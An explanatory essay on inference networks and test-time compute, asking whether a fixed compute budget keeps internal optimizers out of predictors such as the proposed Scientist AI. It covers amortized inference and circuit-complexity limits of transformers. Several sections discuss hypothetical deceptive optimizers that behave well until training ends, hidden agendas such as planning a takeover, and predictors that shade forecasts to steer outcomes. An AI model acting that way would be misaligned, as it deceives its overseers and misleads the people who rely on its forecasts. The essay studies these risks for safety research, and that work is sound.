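# Iterative refinement and test-time compute in probabilistic inference networks

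## What does an inference network compute, and where can extra compute enter?

An inference network is a neural network that maps a question and its context to probabilities, or to samples that follow those probabilities. Statisticians use such networks to get quick answers from models that are slow to solve directly, and some AI safety researchers want to build a general question-answering system around one. The design appeals to them partly because the network has a small, fixed amount of computation for each answer, which leaves little for anything else. But predictions can improve when a network loops, revises, reasons at length or searches before it returns an answer, so developers have reasons to lift that limit. Whether the safety benefit remains depends on what the network computes and what kind of extra computation developers add.

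### The posterior and its price

The quantity that an inference network approximates is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis or answer after the evidence has come in. Suppose that it rains on a given night with probability 0.2. In the morning the grass is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and with probability 0.2 if it did not. Someone looks out and finds the grass wet. Rain and wet grass occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and wet grass without rain has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The posterior for rain is its share of the total:

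P(rain | wet) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16) ≈ 0.53

So the wet grass lifts rain from one chance in five to slightly better than even.

The denominator is hard to compute. The figure of 0.2 for wet grass on a dry night covers sprinklers, dew, a burst pipe and anything else that wets a lawn. Deriving it from a detailed model requires adding up the probabilities of the combinations of these causes. Ten causes that can each be present or absent give about a thousand combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Exact algorithms can exploit structure when few variables interact, but in general the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to show that predicting wet grass from rain is easy, but inferring rain from wet grass requires summing over every cause that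 the question leaves unstated.

Knowing how a world works therefore takes much less computation than answering questions about it. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, give Go as an example. Its rules are few and simple, but playing at champion level takes a very large network.

An older remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through candidate explanations. If run for long enough, it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability, but it starts afresh with every question. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such algorithms "memoryless" and argue that they waste effort when many related questions need answers. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, describe amortized inference as doing computation up front so that a wide range of later queries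 get rapid answers. In the form relevant here, developers train a network once to approximate posteriors and then reuse it for every question. Bengio and Hu compare this to a scientist who spends two decades in school and afterwards answers hard questions in her area quickly.

The training can be surprisingly simple. For the lawn, a simulator generates many thousands of nights from the probabilities above and records for each one whether it rained and whether the grass was wet. The network receives only the state of the grass and outputs a probability q for rain. Its penalty is −log q if it did rain on that simulated night and −log(1 − q) if it did not. Rain fell on 53% of the wet nights, so the average penalty over those nights is

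−0.53 log q − 0.47 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.53. (For dry grass the same procedure settles near 0.03.) Nobody had to compute the posterior at any point. The network drifts towards it because no other number earns a lower penalty. With one yes-or-no input this is a long way round to a short sum, but the recipe stays the same when the input is a whole dataset and the sum is out of reach.

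*Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) follows this procedure with pairs of datasets as the input. After training, each new pair takes a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network's layers, with a fixed number of sequential steps. The approximation holds only for the range of cases the simulator covered. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) widen that range by giving the network a description of the statistical model along with the data. One trained network then produces posteriors competitive with those of the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard MCMC method, with much less computation per answer.

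Some error remains even on inputs similar to the training data, because the network spends the same number of steps on a hard question as on an easy one. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, call the difference between a direct mapping's estimate and a fully optimized one the amortization gap. Most reasons for spending more compute at test time are about closing this gap.

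Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and co-authors in 2025, would put an inference network at the centre of a general predictor. A world model generates theories that explain the data and weights each one by its fit and its brevity, with every extra bit of description halving a theory's prior probability. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over the plausible theories. Exact averaging is intractable, so the inference machine is an amortized network, which can learn largely from synthetic examples generated by the world model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the network that assigns probabilities the Predictor and adds an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate. Both versions are meant to forecast what agents will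 do, and what their actions will cause, while having no preference among the outcomes.

### Optimization inside a predictor

Training searches through possible settings of the network's weights and keeps those that lower the penalty. The safety worry is that the trained network might run a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is called a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, so the designers did not write it and may not know what it is.

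Whether a network meets the definition depends on how it computes its output. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are like the bottle cap in this respect. Good performance therefore cannot show whether a network optimizes internally, since a network that stores learned regularities and one that searches over candidates may give the same answers on every test anyone runs.

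Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a maze. An agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red objects earn the same reward. The difference appears only in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, and by then the agent may be very good at reaching red objects instead of doors.

This matters even for a system that only reports probabilities, because people act on the reports. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider a predictor whose objective is long-run accuracy. A good strategy for it might involve making the world more predictable. They also consider predictions that influence the outcome they concern. A widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, while a forecast of survival can keep deposits in place. Since either forecast may come true once published,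 accuracy does not determine which one the system reports, but a hidden objective could. Errors biased in the same direction on a few consequential questions would also be hard to tell from noise, because users of an approximate network expect some error.

Internal search is dangerous only if the network has an objective that extends beyond the question it is answering. A network that tries several explanations of the wet grass and keeps those that fit is optimizing for the evidence on that question, as its designers would like. It is unsettled how closely search is linked to having a broader objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure for coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

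In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect that no hidden agenda will take hold in Scientist AI, partly because it would worsen the predictions of a network with limited compute. But they also propose giving the network more time. They compare a single pass to a quick intuitive response, which is often incoherent and easy to manipulate, and suggest improving on it with deliberation of variable length.

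### Five ways to spend more on one answer

Test-time compute is computation spent on a particular question after training. Iterative refinement uses some of this compute to feed a network's output or hidden state back in and improve the same answer. Both terms cover methods with little in common. For the question of internal optimization, the two features that matter most are what goes back into the network and who sets the objective of the extra steps.

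| Form of extra compute | What is fed back | Who fixes the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Looping the hidden state | The network's internal numbers | Training |
| Refining a complete output | The previous answer, often with a critique or an error signal | The designer, if a written formula supplies the signal; otherwise training and the prompt |
| Writing out reasoning | The text written so far | Training and the prompt |
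| Sampling many candidates to average or select | Nothing while the candidates are being written | The designer's rule, plus training if a learned scorer ranks the candidates |
| Running a designed optimization procedure | The current estimate or partial solution, with its score | The designer, apart from any learned score inside |

A hidden state is the array of numbers that passes from one layer of a network to the next. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model with 3.5 billion parameters in which one block of layers can run over this state as many times as the user chooses. With more loops, its results on reasoning benchmarks improved, sometimes dramatically, up to a computational load equal to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. The model produces no extra text while it loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes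 that every loop is another full pass through the shared block, so the wait grows with the number of loops, as does memory use in standard implementations. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the scaling of current looped models as unreliable, meaning that more loops do not dependably improve results. Designers do not specify what a loop should improve; the block learns this in training, and people cannot simply read the hidden state to see what it is doing.

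Refinement of a complete output starts from a finished answer. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) gives the basic form for an inference network:

λ ← f(λ, ∇L)

Here λ is the current estimate of the posterior, L is a formula that measures how well the estimate fits the model and the data, and ∇L is the direction in which L changes fastest as λ changes. The network f takes λ and ∇L and returns a better estimate. The designer writes L, and training determines how f responds to it. A language model that revises its own drafts has no such formula. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) describes one such method, Self-Refine, as an iterative loop of feedback and revision. In Self-Refine, the prompt and the model's weights determine what counts as a better draft.

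A language model that reasons in writing produces a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Each token (a word or word fragment) takes one forward pass and then becomes part of the input for the next, so a thousand tokens of reasoning take a thousand sequential passes. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a model working along a single path has no competing path to fall back on, so it can recover from an early misconception only by revising its reasoning as it goes. The goal of the reasoning depends on the prompt and on training, which for several recent models includes reinforcement learning on their reasoning.

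Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the network's own probability but doesn't correct it. Suppose that, in the lawn example, an imperfectly trained network gives rain a probability of 0.6 when the correct posterior is 0.53. A hundred independent samples will contain "rain" about sixty times, and a thousand will bring the average closer to 0.6. A majority vote returns "rain" but doesn't show that the case was close unless someone also reports the vote share. Selection can do better when something outside the candidates checks them. Hariri and colleagues distinguish programmatic checks, such as running code, from learned scorers, which are networks trained to estimate how good a candidate is. Picking the candidate with the highest learned score uses a rule written by the designer to optimize a target learned in training.

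A designed procedure can correct the network's error. Importance sampling, which Ko and Domke offer as an optional extra step, draws answers from the network and weights each by the model's probability for it divided by the network's. In the example, a draw of "rain" gets weight 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3, and a draw of "no rain" gets 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4. Sixty draws of "rain" and forty of "no rain" then have total weights of 18 and 16, so the estimated probability of rain is 18 / 34, again 0.53. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes a family of similar hybrids, in which an amortized network provides the starting point and a written objective guides the improvement. Tree search is also a designed procedure, since its code decides which partial solutions to extend and which to drop.

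In all these cases an engineer can read the procedure and, where it is written down, the objective. The correction on the lawn worked because the model supplied the figures 0.18 and 0.16. Nobody has such figures for a question like whether a new drug will harm a particular patient, so a learned scorer has to supply them. Part of the objective then comes from training, even though the search is ordinary code.

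## Why would a fixed budget per answer keep internal optimization out?

The argument for a fixed budget is that searching takes computation at the moment of answering. A network can apply a stored rule in a few operations, but to search it has to generate candidates and evaluate them. With a small, fixed number of steps per answer, it can evaluate only a few candidates, and doing so leaves fewer steps for everything else. Training should therefore fill such a network with stored rules, and a network that doesn't search has no objective to search for.

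How strong the claim that a fixed budget keeps internal optimization out is depends partly on what "keep out" means. On the strongest reading, the network never searches. On a weaker one, it can search, but too briefly to do much harm. The weakest reading is that search uses up resources, so training tends to remove any search that doesn't improve predictions.

### How much search would training build?

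Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Finding the best of 16 candidates takes 4 bits, and finding the best of 1,024 takes 10. In their toy model an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's response to each kind of situation, but then each kind gets only P/N. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits every time the network runs. The search works on whichever situation has come up, so its contribution is the full x in every case. Each situation then gets a total of

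(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest. A footnote adds that x has a ceiling, because a network has only so much compute when it runs.

The paper does not specify f. Suppose that P = 1000 and f(x) = x², which makes each extra bit of search harder to build than the last. The total then peaks at x = N/2. The table compares that peak with the total a network can reach if its compute limits x to 4.

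| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Total at best x | Total with x capped at 4 | Cost of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 127 | 127 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 53.2 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 28.6 | 6.4 |

The cap makes no difference with 8 kinds of situation, but with 40 it reduces the total by nearly a fifth. A general question-answering system gets very diverse questions, so its developers would have a lot to gain from lifting the cap.

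The cap also doesn't reduce x to zero. At N = 40, a network without search reaches 25 bits, and one with 4 bits of search reaches 28.6. In this model, then, training builds as much search as the cap allows once N reaches 8. The budget limits how strong the search is, which supports the interpretation that only short searches remain.

Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One is that every situation needs its own policy. Wet lawns and wet pavements call for much the same inference, so the effective N may be far smaller than the number of topics. Another is that training finds the best x. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to improve performance at least roughly. A search procedure may only help once most of it is in place, so training could miss it even where it would be useful.

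The same paper also gives reasons to expect more search. To predict people, who often plan and optimize, a network may need the ability to reason about optimization, and it could reuse that ability for its own search. This applies directly to a system like Scientist AI, which has to forecast what agents will do.

The ceiling on x also depends on every answer starting from scratch. If a network can save intermediate results and pick them up later, it can spread a long search over many short answers, so a limit on each answer does little to limit the total. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect this kind of memory to favour mesa-optimizers. Bengio and colleagues exclude it from Scientist AI by making the system stateless, meaning that each answer depends only on the current query.

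### Scarcity without a fixed budget

The 2025 Scientist AI paper also appeals to limited compute, but its argument is different. Bengio and colleagues argue that a theory which explains the data well is unlikely to also contain a hidden agenda, for two reasons. First, the prior penalizes length. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory 1,024 times less probable under the prior, and an elaborate agenda would need many more bits. Second, the network that does the inference never has enough computation to answer everything precisely, so using some of it to work out a long-term plan for taking over would make its predictions worse elsewhere.

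This second argument relies on scarcity and does not require a fixed run-time budget. The paper lists three resources that may be scarce: network size, training time and run-time computation. The argument would still apply if a developer gave the network longer to answer, as long as there was still useful work to do in the extra time.

The paper uses scientific theories to explain how the pressure is supposed to work. Quantum physics covers molecules in principle, but a predictor with limited compute can't use its equations for large ones and does better with the cruder approximations of chemistry. For still larger systems, biological concepts work better than chemical ones. By the same reasoning, theories lose out if they require inference that isn't needed to explain the data, and an agenda would add such inference.

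A fixed budget discourages planning that contributes nothing to the predictions. It does much less to discourage a search that helps with the task but aims at slightly the wrong thing, as with the maze agent that learned to seek red objects instead of doors. In training, that agent's search is as useful as the intended one and need not take any more computation, so limiting compute doesn't favour either.

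A shortage of run-time steps pushes training away from search, but a shortage of weights may push it towards search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. Writing down every turn through a long maze takes a lot of space, whereas a general path-finding procedure is fairly short and works for other mazes too. Bengio and colleagues count both shortages as reasons for the network not to plan. This is plausible for planning that doesn't help with the task, since it takes up weights as well as steps, but useful search can save weights even though it uses steps.

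How often a hidden plan runs also matters. If it interferes with one question in a million and adds 1 to the training penalty each time, the average penalty rises by a millionth, which may well be too small for training to correct. The plan would still occupy some weights on every question, but the resulting loss of accuracy could be tiny.

Finally, the penalty on wasted computation weakens as compute grows. Bengio and colleagues still expect more compute to make the system safer, because its outputs should converge on the correct posterior, leaving no freedom to distort them. This separate argument has to replace the one from scarcity as compute becomes plentiful. In their 2026 paper, they base the safety case mainly on training that never rewards a prediction for its consequences and on the claimed rarity of dangerous predictors, and they do not rely on a small budget or scarce compute.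 They leave open how much compute it would take for an unneeded plan to fit within the budget, and concede in the 2025 paper that this threat needs more research.

### Can the smallest sufficient circuit hide an optimizer?

Even if training selected very strongly for economy, that might not exclude hidden optimizers. In *Open question*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates without loops) that solves a problem can be a "daemon". By this he meant a goal-directed reasoner that predicts well only because doing so serves its goals. Such a reasoner might stop predicting well when its circumstances change.

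He suspected that it can't be. A daemon has to decide whether to predict well. If the answer in training is always yes, the part of the daemon that makes the predictions could do the same job alone, as a smaller circuit without the deliberation. That circuit would also be safer, since it could never decide against predicting well.

This is hard to prove. The natural method would be to show how to construct a smaller circuit from any daemon. But the useful part may be so entangled with the rest that no efficient procedure can extract it, and in the extreme case the daemon could be cryptographically scrambled. Christiano also doubted that the answer would matter much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods are strongly biased toward simple programs, whatever their speed. He still thought that working on the question would produce concepts useful for harder problems.

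Hubinger and colleagues repeated the suspicion as a speculative conjecture in June 2019: no circuit of minimal size or minimal depth is a mesa-optimizer. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, published three months later, Hubinger (2019) argued against relying on it. His construction begins with tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". For a few such tasks, the smallest circuit may store the answers. But stored answers take more gates with each added task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. If each stored answer took 1,000 gates and a learning algorithm took a million, the learning algorithm would be smaller beyond a thousand tasks.

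With enough tasks, then, the minimal circuit contains a learning algorithm, which searches for a model that fits the data it receives and then runs that model. Even the extreme pressure to make the whole circuit as small as possible doesn't require this search to favor small or fast models. The quickest search may return the simplest model that fits, and Hubinger thinks that on complex tasks the simplest model could well be a deceptive optimizer.

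The mathematical part of this argument joins many tasks into one and shows only that if the minimal circuit for the set is deceptive on any of them, then there is a single combined task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. A commenter noticed that the proof uses neither the assumption about search nor any property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other property. Hubinger agreed and replied that the story about search is meant to make the starting assumption believable.

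This is disputed. Another commenter objected that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the direct program, which would be faster. On this view, a circuit selected for economy would contain the direct program, perhaps as a set of branches that first identify the task and then apply good heuristics. Hubinger answered with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. There are too many such functions to store their solutions, and he would be surprised if anything were much faster than a step-by-step search. That seems right for this example, but the construction also requires that the fastest search sometimes return something deceptive, which the example doesn't establish.

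A "minimal" circuit is the smallest one that can do a given task, and for a demanding task it may be enormous. A tight fixed budget could still leave no room for a learning algorithm inside the network, but the network would then fail at tasks that need one. Hubinger's construction is therefore a stronger argument against rewarding networks for using less computation than against a hard cap. He concluded that a penalty on computation can't be the whole solution, though it might be part of one.

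### Preferring speed, and whether training does

Real training favours simple programs to some extent, so a preference for speed would always act alongside a preference for simplicity. Researchers call these preferences priors, which here means the tendency of training to end up with one program rather than another when both perform equally well. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three programs under both priors at once.

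An honest optimizer stores a good approximation of the training objective and pursues it. A "simple deceptive" optimizer stores only a very short goal of its own, so each time it runs it must work out that it is in training and what it should do to pass. A "fast deceptive" optimizer behaves well until it detects that training is over, and that check takes extra code and time. The honest program is shorter and faster than the fast deceptive one, if only slightly, so neither a preference for short programs nor a preference for fast ones favours that form of deception.

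The comparison with the simple deceptive program is closer, because that program is shorter but slower. Suppose that storing the honest objective takes 200 more bits than storing the short goal, and that the deceptive program needs 50 extra steps per run to work out what training rewards. Training then favors the honest program if it penalizes one extra step more than four extra bits. The post suggests that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than deriving it again on each run, because deriving it means considering several wrong candidates. It calls this intuition vague and asks for evidence.

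Based on this comparison, the post suggests giving the network few repeated runs per action, training it, and adding a few more only if it performs badly. The honest optimizer should perform well before there are enough runs for the simple deceptive one to complete its extra steps. This approach fails if the network keeps a memory between episodes, because it could then work out its strategy once and reuse it with almost no extra computation per episode.

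A more basic objection from commenters was that the comparison treats the ability to optimize as a neutral component into which training can insert any goal, when nobody knows whether training builds networks that way. The author accepted that real optimizers would look nothing like the sketched programs, but argued that the comparison of the resources they need still holds. Even if it does, all three programs search internally, so the comparison bears on which objective an optimizer has and gives no reason to think a limited budget prevents optimizers from forming. An optimizer that is honest in the post's sense may also, like the maze agent, have learned an approximate objective that fails in new situations.

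The post also reports Hubinger's concern that a strong preference for speed could make a model perform worse on new data. The concern is based on double descent, a pattern in which a model's errors on new data peak when the model is just large enough to fit its training data and fall again as it grows. If size stands in for running time, the fastest model that fits the data will be near that peak. The author thinks a moderate preference for speed would avoid most of the problem.

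Ordinary gradient descent does not reward speed, although all these arguments assume that something in training does. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) describes gradient descent as adjusting the parameters of a computation whose number of steps, operations per step and memory are all fixed in advance. A network with 50 layers runs through all 50, whether it has the answer after 10 layers or only at the end, and training does not reward it for reaching the answer early. The pressure towards speed comes from developers, who choose the number of layers or repetitions and have reasons to keep it low. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the steps per episode halves the number of episodes they can run.

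The same post still predicts little search inside trained networks, because search uses computation that a better set of heuristics could have used. The toy model caps x but ignores this tradeoff below the cap. If each bit of search displaces half a bit of tuned response, the optimal x falls from 10 to 5 when N = 20, and from 20 to 10 when N = 40. If it displaces a full bit or more, the optimal x is zero however diverse the tasks are.

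So a fixed budget could in principle remove search altogether, but only if heuristics always make better use of the computation. The post notes exceptions such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit, so a network loses little by searching. The post also allows for other kinds of goal-directed computation, such as control, in which a system compares the current state with a desired one and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does.

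Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. In the post, it means evaluating many candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses it for any general method of solving a broad class of problems, even one that examines few candidates. A small budget clearly limits the number of candidates, but it is less clear that it limits a method that reaches good solutions by analogy and abstraction. A network with strong heuristics might need only a handful of evaluations to use such a method.

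### What the budget limits, and how size loosens it

The arguments best support the claim that a fixed budget makes internal search short. This follows directly from the toy model if the system is stateless, and it doesn't depend on training favoring speed. It is also plausible that search uses a lot of compute and that training tends to remove search that doesn't improve predictions, but this doesn't protect against a useful search with a faulty objective. Showing that search will be absent would require showing that heuristics beat it on every kind of question the system faces, which nobody has done for a general predictor.

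How much safety a short search provides depends on how much computation the harm requires. Devising a plan that unfolds over months and adapts to what people do would presumably take a lot of computation, but shading one forecast upwards takes very little. Some of the computation could also happen during training. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on run time to lead training to work out useful heuristics in advance, and a heuristic can carry a bias without any search at run time. Such a heuristic would lack an optimizer's ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, which is the main reason to worry about optimizers.

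The amount of computation in a fixed number of forward passes also grows with the size of the network. A wider network can evaluate more candidates in parallel, and a deeper one has more sequential steps for discarding bad ones, within the limits of what one pass can compute. In the toy model with N = 40, raising the cap from 4 bits to 10 increases the total from 28.6 to 32.5, recovering more than half of the loss from the 4-bit cap without any loop or written reasoning.

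Brute force adds bits slowly. Going from 4 bits to 10 takes 1,024 candidates instead of 16, a 64-fold increase, and each further bit doubles the number again. A search in which each layer discards half of the remaining options would need only six more layers. A larger network can also use its extra size for heuristics instead of search. But a developer who switches to a much larger network raises the ceiling that the argument for a fixed budget relies on, even if the network still gets only one pass per answer.

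## What can extra reasoning steps compute that a single pass cannot?

A larger network can fit more search into one pass, but some problems seem to require sequential steps, and a network with 50 layers has only 50 of them, however wide it is. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and hardware needed to solve them, helps identify these problems and how many extra steps would make them solvable. The main results are about transformers, the networks used in nearly all current language models. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions (called attention), then processes the result independently of the others.

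### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups of different colours stand in a row, and we want to know their order after a list of n swaps, such as "exchange the cups in places 2 and 5". We can find it by going down the list and moving the cups. Each step is easy because there are only 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, but this method takes n steps.

Tracking cups through a series of swaps is harder to finish in fewer steps because the order of the swaps matters. If three cups start as ABC, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives BCA, while the same two swaps in the other order give CAB. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to determine the final arrangement.

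Many helpers working at once can still save time. Each helper combines two neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, and pairs of helpers then merge their results in the same way. With 1,024 swaps, the first round leaves 512 rearrangements, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. A million swaps take 20 rounds, because the number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the number of swaps. No known method finishes in a fixed number of rounds for lists of every length without an impractically large number of helpers.

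### Where a single pass fits

Theorists model this kind of parallel work with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many of them a signal has to pass through, one after another, on the longest route through the circuit, which limits how quickly it can finish. A complexity class groups problems by how fast size and depth must grow with input length.

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of n) and each gate can read any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting easy. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with depth proportional to log n and at most two inputs per gate. The cup problem is in NC¹ because merging two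 rearrangements takes a small circuit, and there are about log₂ n rounds of merging. P is much broader and contains every problem that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can solve in polynomially many steps.

Each of these classes contains the one before it. Most theorists expect all three to differ, but there is no proof, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that even TC⁰ = P remains an open possibility. The cups are useful here because they are among the hardest problems in NC¹: every other problem in the class translates into one about rearranging five objects. A fixed-depth circuit that tracked the cups at every n would therefore make TC⁰ equal to NC¹. (With four cups, such a circuit does exist.)

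A transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within TC⁰ if its internal numbers have limited precision, usually assumed to be a number of bits that grows as log n, where n is the input length. That is enough bits to write down a position in the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the proof, which replaces each operation in the network with a small circuit. Within a layer, each position multiplies short lists of numbers to get a score for every other position, then averages up to n lists using those scores as weights. Majority gates can multiply such numbers, and add up n of them, in a fixed depth. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and because the number of layers is also fixed, a longer input increases the width of the full circuit without increasing its depth.

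If a transformer could track five cups in one pass, for lists of rearrangements of any length, TC⁰ would equal NC¹. Most theorists believe the two classes differ and conclude that no such transformer exists. This conclusion doesn't depend on a conjecture if the transformer uses a fixed number of bits for each number, however long the input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that such a transformer stays within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates, and composing rearrangements of five objects is provably outside AC⁰. They consider fixed precision more realistic because real networks use 16- or 32-bit numbers.

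All of this is about the worst case. A network that fails on some list of swaps might still succeed on almost every list that anyone gives it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore study the best average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach, which they call the ceiling of a task. Their main example uses random sequences of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For long sequences the ceiling is practically 1/60, the accuracy of a blind guess. (This also rests on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different.)

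An inference network limited in this way would give less informative probabilities, but they could still be calibrated. The correct posterior puts all its probability on one of the 60 arrangements. If a single pass can't work out which one, its best output is a probability of about 1/60 for each, which would match how often each arrangement turns out to be right. The bound applies directly to Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, which returns probabilities for all possible answers after one pass. He and colleagues expect the bound to make no difference on the sorting and routing tasks that Jev is meant for, but they predict that Jev could only guess on the rearrangement task.

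### One written token per swap

A chain of thought removes the limit because each written token becomes input for another pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a construction that handles the cups and every other task in which a small, fixed memory changes with each new symbol. Theorists call the corresponding sets of inputs regular languages. After reading the list, the network writes the starting arrangement as a token, then the arrangement after the first swap, and so on. Each later pass finds the next swap in the list and looks up the result in a table of 1,200 entries (120 arrangements × 10 swaps), which a single layer can store. The same network works for every n and writes n + 1 tokens.

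Finding the next swap is the delicate part. The construction encodes positions so that the match between the position q that the network is looking for and a position k in the list is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 only if q = k. When the network looks for swap 3, swap 3 scores 1 and swap 4 scores 13/√170, or about 0.997. At swap 100, the next one falls short of a perfect score by only about five parts in a billion. The proof therefore needs numbers whose precision grows with log n, and a form of attention that ignores every position except those with the top score. It also lets each layer pick out part of the hidden state before rescaling it. Real transformers use softer attention and fixed precision, so they can only approximate this construction, and the approximation breaks down on long enough inputs.

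The same approach works for any computation. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The network can simulate it by writing one token per machine step, which records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and how it moved. To read the tape, the network adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position, then finds the latest earlier step at which the machine wrote there. A chain of t tokens can therefore compute anything the machine can compute in t steps. In the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a Turing machine can simulate the network and its chain in about n² + t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

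How much a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input. If the number of tokens is proportional to n, the network can solve the cups problem and everything else the machine does in about n steps. With polynomially many tokens, it solves exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a chain of only about log n tokens adds little. Li and colleagues tightened this result, showing that the network stays in TC⁰, or in AC⁰ if precision is constant.

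Short chains add little because there are so few possible ones. With four symbols, a chain of log₂ n tokens has 4^(log₂ n) = n² possible versions. A fixed-depth circuit can be large enough to check all n² in parallel and select the one the network would have generated, so it doesn't have to produce the tokens in sequence.

Li and colleagues also show that with T written tokens, a transformer of fixed depth and constant precision can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can, provided that its hidden state grows as log n. One can picture it writing the value of one gate per token. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, had already shown something similar for two basic mathematical tasks. They constructed transformers that solve both tasks by writing out derivations in ordinary mathematical notation, and the size of these transformers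 does not grow with the problem.

Checking a chain can be much easier than producing it. In the cups example, a single pass can simultaneously compare every written arrangement with the one before it and the swap between them, and reject the chain if any step is wrong. But He and colleagues point out that a one-pass scorer loses this advantage when the chain skips the hard steps. If the chain states only the final arrangement, the scorer would have to solve the whole problem itself.

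### Loops and blank tokens

Looping solves the same problem in fewer sequential steps because it can use the helpers' method. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) construct a network that recognizes every regular language by repeating a block of eight layers about log₂ n times and then applying nine final layers. Ten loops handle 1,024 swaps, and each further loop doubles the number. Ten written tokens would not be enough, because each passes on only one symbol, whereas a loop passes on the hidden state at every position, which can hold hundreds of partial results.

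The same paper applies this doubling to finding routes. The task is to determine whether one place can be reached from another in a network of n places connected by one-way roads. After the first round, the transformer has marked every pair of places connected by a route of at most two roads. The limit rises to four roads after the second round and eight after the third. In each round, the transformer checks, for every pair, whether the first place can reach some intermediate place that can reach the second. About log₂ n rounds are enough to determine the answer for every pair. As with the cups, most theorists believe that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve this problem when n is unbounded.

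The route finder also needs n³ blank tokens, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end. Blank tokens, also called padding or filler, add width but not depth, because they give a network more positions to work in but pass no results from one run to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens solves exactly the problems in TC⁰. Adding about (log n)^d loops raises this to exactly TC^d, the class of problems that circuits with majority gates can solve in depth (log n)^d. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that these results depend heavily on depth and numerical precision. It showed that with constant precision, padded transformers never get beyond AC^d, the corresponding class without majority gates.

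| Extra computation | What a fixed set of layers can then solve | Five cups at every n? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Problems within TC⁰ | Believed impossible |
| Polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly TC⁰ | Believed impossible |
| About log n written tokens | Problems within TC⁰ | Believed impossible |
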